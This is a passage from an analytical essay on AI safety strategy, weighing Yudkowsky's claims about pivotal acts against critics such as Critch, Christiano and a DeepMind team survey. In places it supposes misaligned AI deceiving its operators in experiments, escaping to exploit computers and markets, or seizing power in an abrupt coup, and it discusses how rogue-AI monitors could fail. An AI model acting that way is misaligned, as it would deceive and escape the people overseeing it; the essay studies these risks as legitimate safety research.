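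The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to keep looking for such an act, but it hardly matters to a laboratory that has to choose a plan next month, because the laboratory can't use an act that nobody has named.

### Some candidates

| Candidate | Is the AI harmless because it is weak? | Would the act stop every other dangerous AGI for a year? | Do people need the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
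| GPT-4 arguing on Twitter | Yes | No | For the scale, yes |
| Nanobots that destroy only dangerous AIs | No | Yes, if they worked | Yes |
| Metal-eating bacteria | The plan doesn't require an AI | Perhaps, by wrecking industrial society | No, as proposed |
| AI that only proves theorems | Possibly | No known theorem would do it | For the proofs, but not for the rest of the plan |
| AI that helps states verify an agreement | Probably | Only if the states agree and enforce it | Unclear |

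Yudkowsky's own example of a weak act that isn't pivotal is using GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, to improve public debate on Twitter with scientifically literate arguments. He thinks this would be cool, but that Facebook AI Research would still destroy the world six months later. If somebody stopped that laboratory, he thinks an open-source group would destroy the world within the year.

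He is surely right about this example, but he has picked one that is easy to refute. lc suggests that an AI well short of superintelligence might find it easier to help demonstrate the danger to policymakers than to achieve overwhelming hard power. An AI that is extremely good at persuasion would not be harmless, and Yudkowsky counts any system smart enough to treat people as "manipulable machinery" as dangerous if it can communicate with them at all. But an AI can change a legislator's mind without being persuasive. If a model tried to deceive its operators in a well-run experiment, the results might alarm the legislator. Stopping the other projects would then depend on what she and her counterparts abroad did.

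**Nanobots that destroy only dangerous AIs.** *Is this a weak pivotal act* reports often seeing the claim that there are no weak pivotal acts but finding no explanation of it. It proposes a gentler version of burning the GPUs, in which nanobots would eat only "evil AGIs". It says other laboratories would like this, since they could build whatever they wanted and the nanobots would save them from their mistakes. It asks why this act would not count as weak, and suggests that the act may be too active or technically illegal.

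Someone replied that a weak pivotal act is supposed to be safe because it is weak, so a plan that depends on an aligned AGI and would fail catastrophically with a misaligned one doesn't qualify, even if it uses nanobots in an inoffensive way. The author had taken "weak" to mean something like politically inoffensive, and conceded that under the correct definition such an act was very hard to find and probably impossible.

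The gentler version, destroying only dangerous AIs, also takes more ability than destroying all GPUs. The machines would have to work out which AIs are dangerous, which alignment researchers do not yet know how to do, rather than just recognize a GPU. Another reply said that building self-replicating machines that did this reliably would be an incredible feat, and that it was much more likely that something would go wrong and they would start eating other things. The plan might also break treaties and start wars.

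The same confusion can arise over other mild-sounding acts. A commenter under Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) prefers something like Arbital's fast researchers, in which people use an AGI to make thousands of software copies of the best thinkers, and the copies monitor the world's AGI projects and step in before anything dangerous happens. This would destroy much less property than burning the GPUs. The commenter offers it as less destructive and perhaps easier to align, but doesn't suggest that the AGI would be weak.

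In *Is this a pivotal weak act*, the LessWrong user doomyeser claims to have found a counterexample to point 7 and an error in its reasoning. The counterexample is a microbe that decomposes metal all over the world, including GPUs. doomyeser stresses that the post is not advocating this, since it would probably kill a lot of people. The alleged error is that Yudkowsky first calls destroying *at least* all GPUs a mild overestimate of what is needed, but then judges the difficulty by imagining a machine that destroys *only* GPUs. Destroying GPUs along with many other things might take much less intelligence.

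That is a fair distinction, and Yudkowsky doesn't address it in the list. The counterexample still fails, because doomyeser has changed the definition. In the post, a pivotal weak act is one that delays unaligned AGI for a very long time, doesn't pose a significant risk of human extinction, and is achievable in the coming decades. It needn't involve AI. "Weak" here describes how much damage the act does, whereas in point 7 it describes the AI. If people could carry out the act without AI, that wouldn't contradict point 7. If they needed an AI to design the organism, that AI would be working in a field where a misaligned system could do terrible harm, and it wouldn't be passively safe.

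Most of the replies were about whether such an organism is possible. Several said it isn't, or that one able to do the job would destroy far more than intended. One commenter pointed out that if the goal is to collapse industrial society without killing literally everyone, dropping a large enough rock on the Earth would also work, and that idea doesn't take much intelligence to come up with. Another assumed that Yudkowsky's definition excludes the collapse of civilization, since there are several obvious ways to cause it. The list doesn't say so explicitly, but Yudkowsky's standard for success is less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and the loss of most of the world's metal would probably not meet it.

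Yudkowsky himself took the idea of an AI that only proves theorems seriously. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, which the LessWrong user azsantosk posted two months before the list, quotes him from his conversation with Richard Ngo. He imagines aliens who promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence as soon as humanity sends them a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. He thought humanity would then have a plausible way to save the world, because people could try to build a "shallow" mathematician. It would learn enormous numbers of simple proof patterns by playing against itself and search through them very fast, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his picture of intelligence didn't rule it out, and he said he "would pivot there" if a proof were all it took.

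He still saw a risk that an AI that did mathematics as people do might turn out to be good at manipulating them, because people prove theorems with the same reasoning that lets them make stone tools and understand one another. The shallow mathematician was attractive because it might avoid this. So he thought that, at least in this case, an AI could be superhuman at something difficult and still possibly be safe. But there are no such aliens, and nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would stop other people from building AGI.

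azsantosk tried to fill the gap with money. Companies would use the AI's proofs in finance, computer science, engineering and so on to earn perhaps $100 billion. That would pay for an international organization to watch for dangerous AGI research, persuade people to stop it, and support the enforcement of bans. The post puts the annual budgets of the American NSA and CIA at $10 billion and $15 billion, so a single very rich person could fund something comparable for years. azsantosk admits to having spent much less time on the last part, in which the organization actually gets everyone to stop.

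A commenter replied that this looked like two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it, and that the second could start at once if a billionaire or a government paid for it. azsantosk agreed, and said such funding was maybe the most likely way for it to happen. The plan therefore needs the AI only to raise money for the part that might save the world.

azsantosk also wanted to use the AI to attack common forms of encryption and find unknown software flaws. This would make the organization better at spying, but an AI that can do it is harder to describe as harmless. Its safety would depend on who had it and what they did with the results. Another commenter warned that if it earned that much money, somebody would almost certainly try to steal it.

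**AI that helps states verify an agreement.** Governments might be willing to halt AGI development if each could check that the others were complying. One participant in the discussion of the list thought the incentive to cheat would be enormous, and that states probably wouldn't reach an agreement without verification. Narrow AI systems could analyze satellite pictures, electricity use and chip sales to flag sites for human inspectors. These systems would make mistakes, and a misaligned one might deliberately overlook a site, but inspectors could check several systems' results against one another and against their own observations. Because such systems would only flag sites to visit, they are probably about as close to passively safe as useful AI can be.

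It is much less certain that this would stop everyone. Critch's essay proposes an "AI immune system", a much more secure Internet with devices that would physically shut down any infrastructure that seemed to be running rogue AI. In a comment on the essay, Yudkowsky asked how the system's operators would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would inflict on countries that refused. He explained that he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his example to be frank about how scary these things are, and he thinks vague proposals sound less scary mainly because they are vague.

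As algorithms improve, inspectors would eventually have to answer Yudkowsky's question about every computer. But point 7 requires a halt of only a year, and lc thinks serious governments could maintain one for more than two. Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse applies to any enforced halt, with or without AI, and better inspection doesn't resolve it.

It is also unclear whether people need the AI. When Yudkowsky and Soares called for a worldwide halt in 2025, they didn't suggest waiting for better inspection software. If human inspectors with existing methods are good enough, the AI is only a convenience, and the case for using an AGI to stop the others has a different problem, which is that no AI is needed. This candidate is a counterexample to point 7 only if governments are willing to halt, their inspectors can't do the job alone, and a harmless AI would make the inspections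 good enough. Nobody has shown that all three conditions hold. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule them out, and this is the only one of the five candidates that still seems viable.

### Critics who mostly agree

Several people who dispute other parts of the list accept most of this claim, though DeepMind's alignment researchers were divided over it. Mowshowitz, who says he doesn't work in AI safety and lacks technical knowledge of it, summarizes the list in ten statements, one of which is that the only known acts that would prevent further powerful AGIs all require a powerful AGI. He mostly agrees, but hopes there is a path that nobody has found yet.

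He answers point 5 with "Fundamentally, yes," reasoning that either someone performs a pivotal act, which takes unsafe thinking, or someone else builds an unsafe AI. He also agrees with point 6. He is less sure about point 7, because there might be pivotal acts significantly easier than burning all the GPUs, and because he sees no particular reason people couldn't do the dangerous thinking themselves. This is consistent with his answer to point 5, since human thinking isn't exactly safe either. On point 9, he accepts the comparison with a reactor core for the *combined* system of people and AI, but notes that one could imagine putting all the unsafe thinking into the people.

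This suggestion fits the gap in Yudkowsky's argument well. People would come up with the dangerous plan, and a weak, passively safe AI would do the laborious parts they couldn't manage on their own. Mowshowitz doesn't offer an example, which is unsurprising given his views on publishing them.

He is least convinced that five other actors will catch up within two years. He thinks one group might have an insight that nobody else finds or steals, or might simply be much more competent than the rest. He also doubts that thieves would know what to take and how to use it. If he were right, a pivotal act would have fewer projects to stop and more time to do it in, so a weaker act might be enough. The short gaps between today's leading models are evidence against his view.

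Lawsen, who isn't an alignment researcher either, agrees with point 5. He counts "microscope AI", which means training a model and then studying what it has learned without letting it act, as too weak to be enough. On point 7, he says the set of actions that would make the world safe and that people can take with a safe-by-default system is "~empty". He agrees with point 11 less confidently, because narrow systems might speed up alignment research by more than he expects.

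But Lawsen also thinks points 5 and 7 are aimed at a strawman. In the plans he finds more interesting, people align a system that is somewhat superhuman and *not* safe by default, then use it to help with the next part of the alignment problem. Showing that no passively safe system is sufficient doesn't refute such a plan, because the plan doesn't rely on one. Lawsen isn't very hopeful about this approach, because he thinks it is fragile to rely on a method that works slightly past human level to produce something that will fix the method's later failures. But he would like Yudkowsky to respond to this better version.

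On point 6, Lawsen is much less confident than Yudkowsky that every pivotal act must be a discrete, unilateral event far outside the Overton window. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch quotes the passage about weak acts and says he believes it is correct, but he thinks many institutions could end the danger together without any one of them performing a pivotal act.

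## Whether the danger must end by a single act

Critch can agree with point 7 and still reject pivotal acts because people use the term "pivotal act" for three different things. Some mean an outcome, the end of the acute risk period. Others mean a process by which many people and institutions reach that outcome over several years. Still others mean a single action by a small group, such as a laboratory ordering its AGI to burn everyone else's GPUs.

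The last meaning combines two conditions, either of which can hold without the other. "Discrete" describes how suddenly the danger ends, and "by a small group" describes who ends it. Two governments might end the danger on the day they sign a treaty, with thousands of officials involved, while a single company might take ten years to end it alone. Critch mainly objects to one institution ending the danger by itself, while DeepMind's alignment researchers object to the suddenness as well.

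### What points 4 to 6 support

In points 4 and 5, Yudkowsky argues only that somebody has to stop the other projects before time runs out. He doesn't say there how many people must take part or how suddenly they must do it.

In point 6, Yudkowsky writes that people have to align a system that can do "some single very large thing", and that the actors with AGI must act while their number "is few or one". He doesn't argue separately that it must be a single act. The deadline implies this only if no collection of smaller steps could end the danger in time.

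Short lead times give this premise some support. An actor with a lead of only a few months has to use its AGI quickly, and probably only a few people will have time to decide how.

People could start a gradual process to end the danger years before anyone has a dangerous AGI. Yudkowsky's answer in point 7 is that people can't solve the problem right now, which rules out any plan that someone could finish this week. It doesn't rule out a ten-year plan, because people three years into one wouldn't have solved the problem yet but wouldn't be waiting for an AGI to solve it.

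An unfinished process could also make the last step smaller. If governments had already registered every large data centre and agreed on how to shut one down, an actor with AGI would only have to deal with the projects that had escaped these controls. That might still require a dangerous system, but presumably a less powerful one than burning every GPU on Earth would.

Yudkowsky has a better case for acting while few actors have AGI. Six laboratories can agree more easily than sixty, so waiting makes almost any solution harder. That is a good reason to hurry, but it doesn't show that whoever has AGI must be the one to end the danger.

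### Whether history contains any pivotal acts

*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* is mostly a plea to use the term as Arbital defines it. Raemon complains that people stretch it to cover things that delay AGI for a few years or decades. A commenter replied that a delay can count if people have a way to turn it into a good long-term outcome. If a second plan will work as long as humanity survives for six years after the first AGI, a six-year delay is enough. Without such a plan, the delay has to last as long as people turn out to need, and the commenter said the acts Yudkowsky proposes are of this kind. Raemon answered that the people he had in mind had no second plan and seemed surprised when he told them they needed one.

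This standard is demanding, but it concerns only how much an action achieves. Arbital doesn't limit how many people may take part or how long they may take. One of its potential pivotal acts is making some people much more intelligent than anyone alive today, which would presumably take many scientists several decades. Someone could follow Raemon's advice exactly and still expect the danger to end through a long process.

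Another commenter thought people would think more clearly about AI risk if they dropped the term "pivotal act". In their view, the term artificially divides a continuous range of actions and encourages people to think up heroic deeds, which is mostly not how anyone makes a complex system safer. They suspected that it replaces a messy problem with a tidier but harder one, and they challenged others to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

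Rob Bensinger of MIRI found this a very weak argument. He argued that AGI is new, with causes and effects of its own, so a shortage of earlier heroes is weak evidence about it. The rule that single events don't decide complex situations may nearly always be right, but people who rely on it won't see an exception coming, and in this case they would die. Bensinger has little hope that a long process will drift in a good direction without any major deliberate event. He expects humanity to die unless someone uses new technology to stop AGI from spreading.

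The commenter replied that Bensinger had conflated two claims. They thought it highly implausible that no smooth path to safety exists, but plausible that such paths exist and people won't follow one without deliberate effort. They expected incentives to help somewhat, because developers will want alignment for commercial reasons if aligned systems perform better, but they didn't claim that this would be enough.

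One reply compares the problem to making a nuclear power plant safe. Engineers do this with many layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't lead to the next. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, shooting everyone and shutting the plant down safely, but most of a plant's safety comes from its layers of defence.

The comparison works well for a single laboratory, whose engineers control all the layers. It works less well when other people are building their own reactors and some of them think the precautions are unnecessary. Regulators do force precautions on reluctant operators, but they have had accidents to learn from, and the accident Yudkowsky is worried about would leave nobody to learn from it.

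The challenge about history doesn't settle much. Arbital defines a pivotal act as one that makes a large difference a billion years later, and nobody can check whether anything people have done so far meets that definition. Bensinger is right that the lack of a precedent is weak evidence against needing a pivotal act now. But without a precedent, nobody has any practice, which is a reason to be wary of a plan that depends on a pivotal act working the first time.

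Ending a danger by a process has better precedents than ending it by a single act, though on a smaller scale. A reader of the DeepMind team's survey cited the Montreal Protocol. Scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, were damaging the ozone layer. Governments believed them and signed the treaty, and use of the chemicals fell by 99.7%. The reader estimated that the treaty came about 15 years after the discovery. Someone else objected that these chemicals were easy to replace and never mattered much to the economy, and that governments have done far worse on climate change, which has had much more attention than AGI.

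The objection is a good one, since AI companies and their governments want AGI far more than anyone wanted a particular refrigerant. Fifteen years is also a long time if rivals are only months apart. But it is hard to say whether the Montreal Protocol was an act or a process, because governments adopted it on a single day after years of research and bargaining, then spent decades carrying it out.

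Raemon took a position between the two sides. He was happy for people to drop the term "pivotal act", as long as they didn't weaken its meaning. He thought it captured something important, that people actually have to get out of the acute risk period. In his view, many vague plans sound helpful but wouldn't achieve that even if people carried out all of them. He allowed that a plan might instead be one of several that could work together. The commenter agreed that it is worth asking where a plan is supposed to end safely, but didn't accept that the combined effect of many small changes is generally too small.

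### Critch's pivotal process

Ten days after Raemon's post, Critch proposed separate names for outcomes, processes and acts. He agrees that humanity is on a dangerous path and needs a large change of direction, but he objects to trying to get the whole change from a single agent, whether a person, an institution or an AI system.

His example is the "AI immune system", which includes a secure Internet and devices for shutting down rogue AI. If one institution imposed the whole system on the world, that would be a pivotal act. If some companies designed the devices, others built them and various states installed them in their own territory, that would be a pivotal process, even though the resulting system would be the same.

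Critch thinks the process would be safer because people could carry it out piece by piece and because, as he had argued in an earlier post, a laboratory that planned to act alone would frighten its rivals into racing it. He doesn't predict that the process will succeed, since many actors would have to solve many coordination problems. He claims only that it is safer and more practical than relying on one institution.

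Critch quotes the first half of point 7 with approval. Yudkowsky concludes from it that someone must align a strong system, since no weak one can do the job. Critch instead concludes that nobody should encourage a single actor to try, because none can do the job safely. He is less convinced by the second half, and isn't sure whether Yudkowsky is recommending that developers burn other people's GPUs. Yudkowsky denies in point 6 that he is recommending this.

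This is a good reply to the argument about power. Preventing other AGIs may take a lot of power, but fifty governments have a lot of power between them, and no single AI has to supply it.

Dividing the work among many actors doesn't make the immune system any easier to design, however. Critch asks his readers to assume for the sake of argument that it would make humanity safe, and some of the comments are about whether it could work at all. One commenter set out four possibilities:

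- The detectors are imprecise and quick to fire, so they soon shut down every computer.
- They are imprecise and slow to fire, so a rogue AI can probably go unnoticed.
- They are precise and nobody ever updates them, so their designers must have solved a very hard problem without later corrections.
- They are precise and somebody keeps updating them, which gives a rogue AI many more ways to attack them.

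Another commenter, who builds hardware and software systems for a living, thought engineers could make the monitoring computers much harder to hack than people assume. But the commenter doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes anything a computer could look for, and wondered whether the system would fire at a suspected AI in China or Russia. All these problems are the same whether one institution builds the system or fifty do.

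A commenter tried to explain Critch's dispute with Yudkowsky in terms of the Overton window. In this account, Yudkowsky thinks nothing that people can openly advocate would work, while Critch thinks a process could reach the same outcome by steps that people can advocate. Yudkowsky replies that the immune system isn't an example of such a process. Perhaps neither of them could name one.

The policies people can openly advocate have changed since then. Yudkowsky and Soares have called for a worldwide halt, and many employees of frontier AI companies have asked for the tools to slow development. Asking for tools is much less than agreeing to a halt, but it makes Critch's position more plausible than when he wrote.

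The longest defence of pivotal acts in the comments on Critch's post came from the commenter who would like to run thousands of fast copies of the best thinkers. This commenter would accept a process if it turned out to be the most likely way to succeed, but didn't want people to rule out acts beforehand. They guessed that something fairly local and discrete would be necessary, and thought the problem was already too constrained for anyone to discard options. They also worried about committees slowing down good projects, and about plans with so many steps and actors that nobody can see which step is supposed to save the world.

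That last worry seems right about the immune system. A reader can think for a long time about which states would install the devices before noticing that nobody knows how to detect a rogue AI. But a short description of a single act, such as "burn all GPUs", can hide its difficulties just as well.

The same commenter pointed out that "safer" can mean less likely to cause a disaster or less likely to be followed by one. When American regulators held up COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm the tests might do, but the lack of tests did much more harm. In the same way, a laboratory that refuses to attempt a pivotal act may make itself less dangerous without making the world any safer. The commenter favoured slowing the whole field at the time, but thought that slowing a careful laboratory that already had AGI could be suicidal.

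Someone else made the opposite complaint, that thinking in terms of pivotal acts narrows people's options. In their view, it keeps people from considering a process that would probably get another 20% of AI developers to take safety seriously each year, or from asking which small shifts would together change the overall balance.

### What DeepMind's alignment researchers thought

In August 2022, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind's alignment team published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, a survey about the list. It covers eight unnamed team members, who weren't speaking for DeepMind. They rated each point on a scale from "agree" to "disagree", and some added comments. All eight had read the list at some time, but some rated short summaries of the points without rereading the original. The tables sort the ratings for each point by agreement, so readers can't trace one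 person's answers from point to point.

People often agreed with a statement but disagreed about how much danger it implied, and many of them chose "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". The team thinks it should have scored agreement and danger separately. This matters for pivotal acts because someone can agree that no weak AI could perform one while thinking that nobody needs to.

The respondents largely agreed that AGI won't stop at human ability and that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. Even so, point 6 was one of the four points in the list that they disagreed with most. They think people have to end the acute risk period, but they don't assume it will end through "a discrete unilateral action by a small number of actors".

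Points 4, 5, 7, 9 and 30 were among the most divisive. The written comments on these and on point 6 divide as follows:

| Point | Agree | Mostly agree | Unclear | Mostly disagree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: people can't just decide not to build AGI | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5: a very weak system is not enough | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 6: a pivotal act is necessary | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
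| 7: there are no pivotal weak acts | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9: a pivotal act takes a dangerous system | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30: no plan that people can check is powerful enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Not everyone commented on every point, so these aren't vote counts. For instance, both people who commented on point 30 disagreed with it, but the team lists it as divisive, so someone who didn't comment must have viewed it more favourably.

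The respondent who mostly agreed with point 6 still disliked the word "act", because it sounds like a single fast move. They thought a strategy that people can understand, carried out at human speed, would probably be enough. Another respondent thought that people could end the acute risk period without an AGI.

One respondent strongly disagreed with Yudkowsky. In their view, the idea of a pivotal act suggests that a tiny group of people is responsible for saving the world. They instead expected a tiny group to want to build an extremely ambitious AGI while the vast majority of people would rather have many limited systems. They thought an AGI would be more useful for explaining the risks, improving regulation, persuading people to adopt stronger restrictions, and advancing alignment faster than other AI research.

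A reader asked what justified this. Explaining the risks helps only if it eventually leads someone to stop every owner of a powerful enough computer from destroying the world. Making an aligned AI doesn't stop them either, unless its makers do something with it. Yudkowsky would surely agree. The respondent could reasonably answer that a worried majority has governments to act for it, but those governments would then have to stop the computer owners.

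All three people who agreed with point 7 in the comments had reservations. One agreed if a pivotal act means a "discrete, powerful, gameboard-flipping action". The same phrase appears in a conditional agreement with point 9 and a conditional disagreement with point 6, quite possibly from the same person. Someone who holds all three views thinks that no weak system could take such an action, and that nobody has to.

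Another respondent agreed with point 7 if the bar is to "prevent any other AGI from coming into existence". This condition matters because Yudkowsky uses two bars. He begins point 7 by asking for something that prevents other AGIs from destroying the world a year later, but a few lines on he writes of preventing them from existing at all, which is much harder. Governments might meet the first bar without the second by allowing other AGIs but requiring their makers to meet strict safety rules. The survey's summary of point 7 uses the harder bar. Anyone who relied on the summary may have agreed more readily than they would have with Yudkowsky's opening sentence, because it is easier to believe that no weak system could meet the harder bar.

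The third had caveats about cooperation, which also divided people on points 4 and 5. One respondent thought that worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but that cooperation among Western laboratories seemed feasible and might be enough to end the acute risk period, especially if AGI came soon. Relying on Western laboratories alone looks less promising now that a Chinese company is so close behind them.

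Another respondent rejected point 5 because narrow AI might help people cooperate. Two more rejected it mainly on principle. They thought researchers should work out how to end the danger with fairly narrow systems, but said that this was still an unsolved problem. Yudkowsky could accept that description, although he doesn't expect anyone to solve the problem.

Krakovna told a reader that the team's disagreement with point 6 was primarily about facts rather than values. Most of the team thought it unlikely that a small group would have to transform the situation with a discrete action. They also disliked the framing, partly for the reasons Critch gives. Another team member said they didn't expect to eliminate the risk, but thought strategies without a pivotal act would reduce it more than strategies with one. That could be true even if neither kind is likely to work.

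In a later note, Krakovna wrote that she hadn't repeated the survey. She expected the team's opinions to be much the same, or to have moved somewhat further from Yudkowsky's. She had become somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation, because AGI governance had progressed a lot that year and many people had publicly acknowledged the risks. She had hoped that other groups would run the survey too. A few people asked for the template, but it seems that no other group ran it.

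Eight people at one laboratory are a small sample. They also have a stake in the answer, because DeepMind would either have to perform the pivotal act or be one of the projects the act had to stop.

### Whether the phrase exaggerates the power required

In 2026, lc made a related complaint about the phrase "pivotal act". He thinks it makes readers picture something like burning all the GPUs, so they overestimate how powerful an AI must be before it can contribute, and the situation looks more hopeless to them than it is. He would have preferred Yudkowsky to explain instead why he thinks smaller contributions are woefully insufficient.

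The best answer to lc is that contributing isn't the same as doing enough. Arbital keeps its definition narrow for this reason, and gives the example of a researcher who wants a grant for AI safety but would rather write about self-driving cars. The researcher argues that the cars will cause unemployment, which could slow economic growth, which would make countries more hostile to one another, which would make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Even if every step is true, the paper would do almost nothing about the danger. A weak AI could easily contribute in this sense without stopping anyone.

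That answer works against anyone who is satisfied with merely helping. It works less well against lc's example of a pause in AI progress, because a pause would be enough for as long as it lasted, and a fairly weak AI might help bring it about.

Arbital also concedes that people wouldn't need to sort actions into pivotal and non-pivotal if they could reliably estimate how much each one improves the odds. The strict threshold is a substitute for those estimates, which nobody has, so it can't rule out Christiano's alternative of many partial reductions in risk.

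## Christiano's alternative of many partial reductions in risk

Christiano posted his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), two weeks after the list. He had led work on alignment at OpenAI and was running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he had founded to study the problem theoretically. He thought the danger was plausible, and his own research dealt with cases in which almost everything goes badly.

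The reply lists 19 agreements with Yudkowsky and 27 disagreements, and Christiano says he states the disagreements mostly without argument. Disagreement 5, which rejects pivotal acts, is three sentences long. At the end, Christiano says Yudkowsky raises many good considerations, but complains that he asserts things much more confidently than his arguments allow and that nobody has written most of those arguments down where critics can examine them. Yudkowsky's defenders could make the same complaint about disagreement 5, although other items in the reply supply much of the missing reasoning.

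### What Christiano concedes

Christiano accepts more of the case for a pivotal act than his conclusion suggests. In his third point of agreement, he writes that there is a good chance the world would respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone agreed AI was dangerous. He calls it wishful thinking to answer a story of doom with "we wouldn't let that happen". In 2019 he gave humanity about even odds of rising to such a challenge, and COVID-19 lowered his confidence.

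Christiano's agreement 12 is a milder version of Yudkowsky's point 4. He writes that not building powerful AI "appears to be a difficult policy problem", because it takes a kind of cooperation between countries that has often failed even when the stakes were obvious and they had much less to gain by cheating.

Christiano also allows that there may be little warning. In agreement 7, he says an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup, in which AI systems permanently take power from people who have little opportunity to resist. In agreement 10, he expects AI to become wildly superhuman, probably without any strong technical obstacle right around human level. He thinks the time between weak AI and very strong AI may be short, and that AI could easily go from doing a tiny minority of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years.

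These concessions make his alternative harder to defend, because he can't assume that governments will act sensibly once they see the danger, or that everyone will have decades to respond.

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, commented that he agreed with agreement 3 as written but thought there was also a decent chance of a somewhat productive response. He noted that governments' first reactions to COVID-19 ranged from highly incompetent, as in the United States, to quite competent, as in Taiwan. This is a useful correction because the average response matters less if a few competent governments can do most of what is needed, though it is less reassuring if the leading AI companies are based in countries with incompetent governments.

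In a comment under the reply, Christiano put the risk of losing control of the future in this way at more like 20% than 99.99%, and he thought extinction was a bit less likely than that. One reader, who had guessed his figure was between 30% and 90%, was relieved.

The difference between estimating the risk of catastrophe at 20% and at 99.99% explains much of the disagreement about pivotal acts. Someone who thinks the world already has an 80% chance of survival will naturally look for ways to raise it to 85% and then 90%. For someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand, doubling it still leaves catastrophe almost certain, so it makes more sense to look for something that changes the whole situation.

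### What aligned AI could do without a pivotal act

In disagreement 5, Christiano calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act "misguided". He thinks people can use aligned AI to reduce the danger in other ways, such as advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. He writes that "no particular act needs to be pivotal" to greatly reduce the danger.

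These measures work in different ways, but each is a partial risk reduction, meaning it lowers the chance of catastrophe without ending the acute risk period by itself.

**Alignment research** makes it less likely that the next powerful AI will be misaligned. The first laboratory to have a capable, aligned system could use it to find flaws in the methods for training its successor, then publish what it learned. A rival that adopted the better method would be safer even if nobody had stopped or persuaded it. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must succeed on the first critical try, but he thinks experiments and failures can teach them a lot beforehand. Aligned AI would let them do more of that work in the time available.

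**Demonstrating the danger** changes what developers and governments do. Some projects might stop, and others might take more care. Christiano's agreement 3 weakens the case for this measure more than for the others, since people can find a demonstration completely convincing and still respond badly.

**Using up free energy**, meaning resources and opportunities that nobody has claimed yet, leaves less for a rogue AI to exploit. Suppose a misaligned AI escapes into a world where no other AI is nearly as capable. It could break into badly protected computers, make money by trading against slower humans, and be the first to invent useful technology. If many obedient AIs of similar ability had been at work for a year, they would have secured the computers, made the profitable trades and developed much of the technology. The escaped AI would still be dangerous, but it could no longer grow so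 much faster than everyone else.

The defenders who used Claude Mythos Preview to find software vulnerabilities did this on a small scale. Later systems could not exploit the flaws they fixed. The comparison is imperfect, because a vastly more capable AI might find flaws that neither Mythos nor its users would recognise.

Christiano assumes that the helpful AIs exist before any AI can overpower everyone. In disagreement 2, he says that Yudkowsky's story, in which a single failure quickly leads to microscopic machines killing everybody, is what would happen if someone were magically handed an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it. He expects that before such an AI exists, earlier systems will have either killed people in more boring ways or radically advanced human research. In disagreement 4, he says there is no crucial threshold at which AI becomes smart enough to improve itself.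 He expects AIs to do research much as people do and to get gradually better at it. Disagreement 5 depends on whether AI becomes useful enough before it becomes dangerous enough, which is a separate dispute.

Christiano's plan also depends on the helpful AIs being aligned. He doesn't say that a passively safe system would be enough, so his plan isn't a counterexample to point 7. It is closer to the plans Lawsen wished Yudkowsky had addressed, which start with aligning a fairly capable system. Yudkowsky could reply that aligning the first such system is already the hard part. Christiano could answer that this is much easier if the system only has to write good research papers.

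The two men also disagree about how much of a plan survival requires. Yudkowsky writes in the list that a surviving world would have a plan by now. In disagreement 26, Christiano says he doesn't think surviving worlds have a plan in that sense, and that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have a clear picture of what successful plans look like. Many partial reductions in risk don't add up to a plan that anyone can write down and check from beginning to end. That is some evidence against relying on them, but people have dealt with many large problems without such a plan.

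### Six projects

A simplified example with illustrative numbers shows how much partial measures could achieve. Six projects are each about to run a powerful AI, and each independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶. If something stops five of the projects, the chance falls to *p*.

With *p* at 90%, stopping five projects cuts the total risk by only about a tenth, from about 99.9999% to 90%. With *p* at 5%, it cuts the risk by about four fifths, from 26.5% to 5%.

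Christiano also proposes measures that reduce the risk from projects that go ahead. To include them, let *p* be the chance that a project's AI is misaligned multiplied by the chance that a misaligned AI succeeds in causing a catastrophe. Suppose demonstrations persuade three of the six projects to stop. For the other three, alignment research halves the chance of misalignment, and using up free energy halves the chance that a misaligned AI succeeds. Three projects then go ahead, each with a quarter of its original risk.

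| Risk from each project at the start | All six go ahead | Only one goes ahead | Three go ahead at a quarter of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9999% | 90% | 53% |
| 50% | 98.4% | 50% | 33% |
| 30% | 88.2% | 30% | 21% |
| 5% | 26.5% | 5% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 1% | 0.7% |

In every row, the three halvings together do better than stopping five projects out of six. This is the best argument for disagreement 5. The effects of the measures multiply, so together they can do more than one very impressive measure that leaves the remaining project as dangerous as before. None of them is decisive alone, and somebody who judged each one separately by Arbital's standard might dismiss them all.

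The example also shows a weakness in pivotal acts. If the sixth project stops the other five, it has to run its own AGI to do so, and it still faces its own risk of 90%, 30% or 5%. A laboratory therefore can't make up for bad alignment by being very good at stopping rivals. Yudkowsky knows this, which is why he spends most of the list on alignment.

Yudkowsky would object to the halvings. He expects alignment to be so hard that a year of assisted research wouldn't halve the chance that a powerful AI is misaligned, and he expects a superintelligence to succeed no matter how many trades and software flaws other AIs had exploited first. If neither chance falls and half the projects stop, the total in the top row falls from 99.9999% to 99.9%. So when alignment is very hard, partial measures start from a worse position and probably also work less well.

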